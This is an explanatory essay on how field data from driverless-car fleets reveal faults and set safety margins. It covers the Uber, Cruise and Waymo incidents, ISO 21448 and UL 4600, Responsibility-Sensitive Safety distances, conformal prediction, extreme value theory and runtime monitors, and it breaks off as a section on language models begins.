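On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

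The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for that class, such as continuing along a lane. It assigned pedestrians no such goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before changing to "bicycle". After nearly every change, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. It calculated that a collision was likely only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and the car hit her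 at 39 miles per hour.

A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, would have been just early enough for the car to stop without emergency braking. The car was still about 48 metres away, and it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 miles per hour within the software's limits for ordinary braking.

Investigators found that the design of Uber's self-driving system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the situation was unanticipated only because Uber's engineers had left it out. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves before the fatal one. Most were minor rear-end collisions, which provide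 little evidence about how software predicts a pedestrian's path.

Uber relied on a human operator to catch such errors, and the NTSB names the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's system available again.

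### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her before stopping. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with NHTSA, explains the second movement. After a collision, the software chose whether to stay still or pull out of traffic based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car, and the software misread the impact as a side collision and pulled out of traffic. That response is sensible after many side collisions, but here it made the pedestrian's injuries worse.

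Cruise learned of the fault from the injury. Its engineers then spent three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. According to the report, the search took this long partly because the circumstances were rare. Cruise paused its driverless fleet and updated the collision software on its supervised test cars. Cruise says the car would have stayed still with the update.

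### A pole in an alley

In Phoenix on 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. According to The Robot Report, the car was moving at 8 miles per hour, and the poles stood at road level with no curb. Nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface. The software gave the pole a low damage score, meaning it predicted little harm from a collision. The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

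If each condition held independently in one of every 100 pullovers, all four would coincide once in 100 million. Tests that cover every pair of conditions, which EASA asks for in learned systems for aircraft, could miss a failure that requires four conditions at once.

Waymo updated its software to respond better to poles and added hard edges around them to its map. A post on a road-safety blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), calls the map change only a workaround, because the whole surface of the alley is drivable. That criticism is fair, since the map edit protects the cars only from poles that someone has marked, while the software change could also help with unmarked ones.

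### School buses after an update

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had an older feature that moved the car out of the way if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two requirements came into conflict after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the signals were still active.

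Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The cases led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Meanwhile, NHTSA had opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus near children who were getting off. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

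According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more violations after the update and wanted Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus before any other vehicle did and sent a remote worker a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. So even when the software responds correctly, a mistake by a person in the system can lead to a violation.

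The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had anticipated dark signals and designed the cars to treat them as four-way stops. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But the cars could also send requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and these requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Cars waited at junctions with their hazard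 lights flashing, and some blocked each other.

Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, a car gets an answer almost immediately. At 50, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. No test of one car at one dark signal would reveal this, because the failure depends on how many cars send requests at once. IoT Insider reports that Waymo attributed the problem to procedures it had designed early in deployment.

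Waymo told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then began giving the fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars would cross affected junctions more decisively. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company also planned to improve its emergency procedures.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo paused freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that in some cases failed to recognise the construction zone and in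 others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November (Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*), and three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November.

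California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). As of late November, Waymo had no final remedy.

Engineers had certainly thought of freeway construction, which is an ordinary event, but they had not covered all its variations, such as a closed ramp, a gap between cones, or a line of police cars. Thirteen incidents in spring did not provide enough information to prevent 11 more in autumn, even after a major software update. Outsiders don't know how many closures the cars passed correctly, so they cannot tell whether the update reduced the failure rate.

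### From an unusual moment to a fix

Driverless fleets record far more data than engineers can review, so they must first decide what to keep. A trigger is a rule that saves the seconds before and after a specified event, such as hard braking, a request for remote help or a disagreement between radar and camera. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said his team had written 221 triggers for customers' cars while developing a system that measures distance and speed with cameras alone.

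Engineers can also run new software silently. It receives the same sensor data as the software in control and calculates what it would do, but cannot steer or brake. The computer records when the two versions' outputs differ. In the school bus case, a silent trial of the August release could have shown that it would drive on while the old version waited.

Someone would still have had to notice that the two versions disagreed. If two versions differ once in 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week produces 200 cases a week, and people can review them all. If they differ once a mile, the fleet produces two million, and engineers need another rule to select the important ones.

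Once engineers have an example, they search older logs for similar scenes, as Cruise did, to find out how often the situation arises and how the cars responded. They then rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary it. For a school bus, they might change the distance, the light, the position of the stop arm and the traffic behind the car.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that replaying a recording is not enough for this, because the recorded traffic doesn't react when the car behaves differently. Silent running has the same limitation, since the log shows that the new version would have driven on but not what would have happened next. In a closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles respond to the car.

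Engineers then retrain the networks or change the rules, and test the result on scenes they did not use for training. Finally, they add the original scene and its variations to the regression tests that every later release has to pass, because changes elsewhere in the software can bring the faulty behaviour back.

Waymo also uses an AI system called the Critic to search for undesirable driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week, and in tens of billions of simulated miles. A separate onboard system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo described these methods in August 2026, after the first series of freeway incidents and before the second, so they did not prevent a known problem from recurring.

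### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, is one of two standards that give this work a structure. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
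|---|---|---|
| Known | One dark traffic signal, which the car treats as a four-way stop | A flooded road that the car enters at reduced speed, after the first report |
| Unknown | An odd scene that the car handles well and nobody notices | The pole in the alley, before the collision |

Engineers look for unknown hazardous situations through tests and field data, and then try to make the known ones safe, for example by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive on the day in April 2026 that an empty one drove into floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road. But CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

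A software update can also make a known situation hazardous again without anyone knowing, as the August 2025 release did with stopping for a school bus. An entry in the "known and not hazardous" box is therefore valid only for a particular version of the software.

The standard requires test data that represent the real world well. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, object that it gives no practical guidance on collecting such data. They propose identifying which combinations of conditions a data set lacks, adding examples of them and checking whether the network does worse on those examples. In two small studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, performance fell on the enlarged test sets, so the additions had exposed weaknesses. Many inputs would still be untested, so they also recommend monitors that detect unfamiliar data during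 operation.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a written argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

For example, a company might claim that its cars wrongly pass at most one in 100,000 stopped school buses. If the fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses a week, it should wrongly pass an average of at most 0.1 a week. If the claim were true, two in the same week would happen at most about 0.5 percent of the time, so two would be enough to question it. An injury rate would take far longer to reveal the problem. But each indicator measures a specific claim, so a safety case with no claim about how quickly remote staff respond during a power cut would have had no indicator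 for that failure.

### Finding dangers before they cause harm

Waymo's recalls support the view that operating a fleet can reveal many dangerous situations before anyone is injured. *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars had minor collisions with the same pickup truck in Phoenix on the same day, as a tow truck pulled it backwards at an angle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. Waymo's engineers had identified that problem before NHTSA began to investigate. Together with the pole, the 12 school bus citations and the autumn freeway incidents, these recalls cover more than 40 events without a reported injury.

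This is good evidence that minor events can expose serious faults, but weaker evidence that the dangers were small. If 11 cars enter closed freeway lanes without a collision, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of a collision is still about 24 percent per entry. The limit is higher if several of the cars entered the same zone under the same conditions.

There is less public evidence for silent running. Karpathy said that Tesla's camera system went through seven rounds of it before release. The number of rounds shows how much effort the company put in, but not how many dangerous situations those rounds found or missed.

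Some faults are discovered only after a collision. Engineers changed the software only after the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, which had severe consequences for the pedestrians. In May 2026, a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer's hand signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Tiền Phong reports that the software did not retain the instruction, so the car drove on and hit another vehicle. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had also discarded information it still needed, the pedestrian's earlier positions. Engineers had eight years to learn from that crash, but they would have had to recognize that the lesson also applied to hand signals. Waymo completed its update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

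A fix for one situation can be wrong in another. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. Understanding AI speculates that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise case, but Waymo has not confirmed this. The two cases show that neither "pull over" nor "stay still" is a safe rule for every collision with a person.

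### Duties to monitor vehicles in service

In Europe, field monitoring is a condition of approval. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents, correct gaps discovered once the cars are on the road, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. EU Regulation 2022/1426 similarly requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to maintain a safety management system for as long as the vehicles are in use and to report on their safety in service. UN member countries have also negotiated a broader regulation on automated driving that includes monitoring and reporting.

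The United States relies more on reports filed after something has gone wrong. Companies are subject to NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and manufacturers must file a recall report when they determine that a defect affects safety. Neither requires a company to search its logs for unfamiliar situations. In Austin, much of the evidence came from the school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles.

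## Setting safety margins from field data

Manufacturers can use fleet records to set safety margins as well as to fix individual faults. Aircraft engineers did this when they took gust speeds from airline records and required wings to carry 1.5 times the highest expected load. For a driverless car, the most familiar margin is the distance to the vehicle ahead. Engineers can set a margin by measuring the quantities in a rule they have already proved, taking it from a list of past errors, or extrapolating from near misses to collisions.

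### A proved following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules written as mathematics. No car can avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from swerving into it. The rules are therefore meant to keep a car from ever causing an accident, as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits.

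The simplest rule concerns two cars in one lane. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as the limits allow. The car behind accelerates until it responds, and then brakes more gently than the car in front. The safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

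Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, own braking of 4 and lead braking of 8. The distance is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres.

The proof that this is enough is by induction. Two cars cannot collide without first coming closer than the safe distance. When they reach that distance, the rear car has just enough room to respond and brake to a stop. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. The proof covers every combination of speeds and any length of journey.

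It does not cover a lead car that brakes harder than B. If recorded braking reaches 9, the safe distance rises to 46 metres, and a car that still keeps 43 could hit the one ahead at about 17 kilometres an hour. With the other values unchanged, the distance depends on B as follows:

| Hardest braking expected of the lead car (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 4.4 | 23 m |
| 6 | 35 m |
| 8 | 43 m |
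| 9 | 46 m |
| 10 | 48 m |
| No limit | 68 m |

The last row is calculated as if the lead car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption as too defensive for normal traffic and want regulators to set the values.

The rear car's own braking matters more. If a wet road halves it to 2 metres per second squared while the lead car still manages 8, the safe distance grows from 43 to 101 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe distances at 25 metres per second ranging from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one on a good surface.

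Koopman and colleagues also found that the original proof assumes the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. If it brakes harder, the formula can give a distance at which the two cars would overlap partway through braking, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. They therefore added the condition that the gap between the cars must stay positive throughout. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical scenarios for testing driverless cars, also requires both this condition and the original one.

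No single distance suits both ice and dry pavement, so Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its region. This identification is easier to check against field data than a whole driving policy, but a patch of ice under one wheel is enough to make it wrong.

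### Measuring the values in the rule

An industry standard, IEEE 2846, lists what a driverless car's safety model must assume about other road users. When the car is following another, the only required assumption is a limit on how hard the car ahead brakes. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes the person's speed and how quickly they can change direction. The limits have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which a presentation by IEEE (2022) defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. Judging whether a behaviour meets the second condition requires field data.

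The standard appeared in April 2022 and has a 2025 amendment. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values for the limits, according to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* calls the values in the company's RSS software library "only suggestions". German law sets a definite figure, allowing a driverless car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared.

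Recorded driving usually suggests much lower values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen and set each limit to the most extreme value recorded. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 metres per second squared. With the other values from the example above and Koopman and colleagues' correction, that gives a safe distance of about 2 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, the speed limit on those roads, but the car behind would need 25 metres if the car in front braked at 8 metres per second squared.

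highD, a larger set of drone recordings from German motorways, contains harder braking. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses a maximum of 4.4 m/s² for cars, taken from highD, while several other safety measures it compares use values between 6 and 9.82 m/s². If a car programmed with the 4.4 m/s² maximum followed 23 metres behind another at 72 km/h, and the lead car braked at 8 m/s², it would hit the lead car at about 46 km/h.

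Measurement errors can make a recorded maximum too high. *Evaluation of false alarm alarms in truck FCW* (Bao, Wang and Yu, 2024) sorts 450 events where truck drivers avoided a collision into three groups, and reports braking of 1.21 g (nearly 12 m/s²) for one group. Koopman and colleagues say most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g, so the figure may be an error.

A recorded maximum can show that an assumed braking limit is too low, but not that it is high enough. One reliable recording of 9 m/s² refutes a limit of 8 m/s², while thousands of gentle stops don't show how hard the next driver will brake. Tyre friction gives a better upper limit, and Germany's value of 10 m/s² is close to it. Assuming 10 m/s² instead of 4.4 m/s² adds 25 metres to the required following distance at 72 km/h.

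Several studies try to reduce that drawback by fitting RSS to ordinary driving. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) used data from Los Angeles in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*. They included both safe driving and dangerous moments so they did not need many collisions. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) replayed 6,146 car-following cases from Shanghai, including 223 near crashes, in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*. They found the original rule overly conservative and replaced the greatest possible acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier. RSS made at least 80 percent of the near crashes less severe. With one of the two controllers they tested, the average minimum time to collision in most near crashes rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

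Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, fitted the rule to nearly 400 conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians, again from Shanghai. In simulated replays, RSS was safer than both human drivers and ordinary automatic emergency braking. These results are encouraging for the rule itself, but in a replay the simulated car usually receives the pedestrian's true position, and there are far too few conflicts to estimate how often a fitted limit will fail.

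*SafeCast* (2025) infers limits such as maximum braking from the recent movements of nearby vehicles, so the limits adapt to the scene. This makes predictions less cautious, but a few seconds of gentle braking do not show how hard a car can brake. If the safety margin shrinks in calm traffic, it may be smallest just before an emergency.

Field data can also show that a rule is missing. In an example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), fleet records showed that other vehicles were cutting in front of the automated car because traffic in the next lane was congested. The engineers added a limit on how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes, since a longer following distance would not have addressed the cause.

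### Conformal prediction

If 328 braking events have been recorded and the next one comes from the same conditions, each of the 329 is equally likely to be the hardest, so the chance that the new event exceeds the old maximum is 1 in 329. Conformal prediction uses this argument to set safety margins. It works for any error distribution, however complicated the network that produced the errors.

An engineer first collects n errors, for example by how many metres a camera network overestimated the distance to the car ahead. For an accepted miss rate a, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

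k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

With 99 records and a miss rate of 5 percent, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the car subtracts 1.8 metres from every distance it measures. It then has to measure a gap of about 45 metres to meet the 43 metres that RSS requires.

The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it stays within the margin if it takes one of the lowest 95. The argument requires the records and the new error to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The network does not have to be accurate, because a poor network has larger errors and therefore gets a larger margin.

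Since k cannot exceed n, the method needs at least

n = 1/a − 1

records. For a 5 percent miss rate, that is 19. For one in a million it is 999,999, and for 10^−9 it is about a billion. With fewer records, the method cannot give a finite margin.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces a billion records in about 28,000 hours, but neighbouring pictures are nearly identical, so they are not a billion separate pieces of evidence. A miss rate of 10^−9 per picture would also allow one miss about every 28,000 hours. With one record per hour, the engineers would need a billion hours of data to reach a miss rate of 10^−9 per hour. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that a common alternative from learning theory needs a number of records proportional to 1/a², so conformal prediction needs fewer.

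The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of records the engineer might have collected. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) gives the distribution of the true miss rate for a single set. With 99 records and a target of 5 percent, about one set in ten produces a margin whose true miss rate is above 8 percent. With a target of a and the minimum of 1/a − 1 records, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds a is about 37 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3/a records, the same number as in the 3/t rule.

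The overall miss rate is also an average over situations. If the network misses 4 percent of the time in clear weather and 54 percent in fog, and 2 percent of the records come from fog, the overall rate is 5 percent. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that overall coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for fog if they have enough foggy records, but they cannot do this for a condition they did not anticipate. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a related weakness. A conformal region can contain most outcomes and still miss a rare group far from the others, such as the few cars that turn left where nearly everyone drives straight.

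The guarantee fails if conditions change after the engineer collects the records. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) describes this problem for planners that use conformal regions to avoid moving obstacles. It proposes using a generative model to represent the new environment and adding a margin for the difference between that model and reality. This method kept the planner safe under several kinds of change, but only in a simulator.

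Such robust versions require a limit on how much the probabilities of events can change. If no event has become more than one percentage point more likely, a method set to a 4 percent miss rate still guarantees a miss rate of at most 5 percent. For a target of 10^−9, engineers would need to know that the change is smaller than 10^−9, and no field record could show that.

Changing a safety margin can make the data used to set it out of date. If a car leaves a longer gap, more drivers may cut in, so the records from before the update no longer describe the traffic around it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for groups of interacting machines, where updating the margins changes how each machine behaves and can invalidate the original guarantee.

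Another approach adjusts the margin during operation. In a simple version, the car increases its margin by 9.5 centimetres after each miss and reduces it by 0.5 centimetres after each success. These changes balance when one prediction in 20 is a miss. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves that a method of this kind reaches its target rate over long periods without any assumptions about the data. But *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that such methods provide no guarantee for any individual moment. All the misses could come during the first minutes of fog. This is acceptable for minor errors, but not when a miss means a collision, because the margin increases only after the miss.

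### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory can set margins for events too rare for conformal prediction to cover with the available records. It assumes that the most severe events follow a particular curve and extends that curve beyond the data. Leahy and colleagues used this approach to project truck loads to 75 years from a few years of data.

For traffic, researchers often use the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. They choose a threshold and count every encounter below it as a near miss. If y is how far the time to collision falls below the threshold, the theory gives the chance that a near miss is at least that severe as approximately

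(1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. Its scale σ measures how much near misses typically vary, and its shape ξ describes how quickly severe ones become rare. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this method to near misses in simulated traffic. The calculation uses no crash records.

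With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, y is 1.5 for a crash. If the near misses give σ = 0.3 seconds and ξ = −0.1, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is

(1 − 0.5)^10 ≈ 0.001,

or one crash for every 1,000 near misses. A fleet could learn this from near misses alone, long before it had enough crashes to count.

The answer is very sensitive to ξ. If ξ is 0 and σ stays the same, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ) and predicts about seven crashes for the same 1,000 near misses. If ξ is −0.2, the curve ends at the point of collision, so the model predicts no crashes. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, so the data could not rule out either value.

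The best-known comparison with real crashes is Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko's 2006 study of right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), they measured the time between one vehicle leaving a point and another reaching it, and used this to estimate crash frequency without accident data. At seven of the 12 intersections, the estimate fell within the range consistent with the crash counts in police records. They calculated that it would take three to six weeks of observation to match the precision of four years of crash counts.

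This result supports the method for a common type of crash at fixed locations. The test is weaker than a forecast, because the crashes had already happened when the researchers made their estimates. A range based on a few crashes is also wide, so an estimate can fall within it and still be wrong by a large factor. And the test concerned human drivers at rates of roughly a few crashes a year, far higher than the rate for a system meant to fail at most once in a billion hours.

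Extrapolation assumes that severe events are more extreme versions of milder ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this holds for difficult, rare cases. Most near misses involve a driver who saw the danger and braked late. A car whose network never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, and its record may contain no near misses of that kind before the first collision. A curve fitted to late braking would not include that risk. Researchers can fit a separate curve for each cause, but only for causes they already know about.

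The measure of closeness can also miss dangerous events. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) took a collision from a driving data set and moved one car's path sideways in small steps. A score based on time to collision fell from its highest value to zero when the path moved by 2 centimetres, because the two cars no longer overlapped. A record of near misses based on this score would leave out a car that passed with almost no clearance. The study's own risk score changed gradually over the same range. This makes it more suitable for extrapolation, but gradual change alone does not show that the score predicts crashes.

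Extreme value theory can also set a margin for measurement errors. If 100 of 10,000 recorded distance errors exceed 2 metres and the scale parameter σ is 0.4 metres, the margin for a miss rate of 10^−9 is about 5 metres when the shape parameter ξ is −0.1, 8 metres when it is 0, and 18 metres when it is 0.1. Conformal prediction would need a billion records to give any margin at this level. Extreme value theory can give a margin from the 100 large errors, but the choice among 5, 8 and 18 metres depends on an assumption about ξ that 100 errors are barely enough to test. Researchers have also used this kind of extrapolation to forecast rare outputs of language models.

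### Runtime monitors

A safety margin protects people only if something enforces it. In a car, a runtime monitor can enforce it. This is a small program that overrides a learned system's decisions when they cross a limit, like the monitor in the Collins and Boeing demonstration. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes RSS as a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions, and IEEE gives the example of a similar design in which a monitor checks each path the planner proposes.

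In the earlier example, both cars drive at 20 metres per second and the gap is 44 metres. The monitor calculates a safe distance of 43 metres and lets the learned planner drive. The lead car then slows to 19 metres per second, which raises the safe distance to 45.6 metres. The gap is now too small, so within half a second the monitor must replace the planner's command with braking of at least 4 metres per second squared. It returns control to the planner when the gap is safe again.

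This check uses only the gap, the two speeds and a few fixed values, so engineers can prove it correct for every input. In heavy traffic, the monitor treats each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest resulting limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that these limits never contradict each other. With 20 vehicles nearby, the monitor makes 20 small calculations instead of considering every combination of what the vehicles might do.

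*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs of the rule for following another car and of a rule for cars driving towards each other, and uses the proved models to guide safety at run time. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues translated RSS into signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time, so that a program can automatically check whether a recorded drive followed the rules.

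A monitor can also use a conformal margin to act before a limit is crossed. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method that predicts whether a system will break a rule later in its run, allowing for prediction errors and changed conditions. In tests on a robotic arm under changed conditions, the method reached its target of being right 80 percent of the time. A version that made no allowance for the change also reached the target because it was already cautious, so this was a weak test of the allowance. An 80 percent target is also far below what a car's brakes would need.

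Monitors that intervene too often create other problems. Bao and colleagues compared a truck's collision warnings with RSS and found that more than 30 percent were false alarms when the following distance was below 7 metres or above 20. A driver can ignore a false warning, but if a monitor brakes in response to one, the car behind may hit the vehicle. Concern about false alarms was also why Uber's system delayed for one second in the Tempe crash.

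A monitor's greatest weakness is its source of information, because wrong inputs can make it fail even when its proof is correct. To check for a gap of 44 metres, the monitor relies on a network's estimate from a camera image, and the same network often informs the planner. If the true gap is 40 metres and the network estimates 50, the planner drives on and the monitor does not intervene. If the network does not detect the vehicle at all, the monitor has no distance to check.

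Koopman and colleagues state that RSS needs correct measurements as well as correct physics. IEEE 2846 excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope. A conformal margin can cover errors in the network's distance estimates if engineers have independent measurements to compare them with. It does not cover undetected objects, because the network outputs no distance for them.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) finds that the probability of overlooking a hazard strongly affects a car's safety, and that suitable field data exist for only some of the values in its model. If a car meets a hazard once in 100 hours and overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it drives towards an unseen hazard once in a million hours, however well its monitor works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death in a billion hours.

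Their solution is to have at least two independent sensing systems detect every object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. If each system makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if fog or an unusual object causes even one in 1,000 of those errors to coincide, the rate of joint failure is about 30 times too high. In 100,000 hours, each system would make only about three errors, too few to show whether they coincide that often.

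## Field data on language models

A car's safety margin can be a distance in metres. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for language models, so developers mostly count unwanted outputs, in tests or in real use.

### How far proof has come

The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition uses text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. A separate network first converts each sentence into the 30 numbers that the classifier receives, and a proof about the classifier does not cover that conversion.

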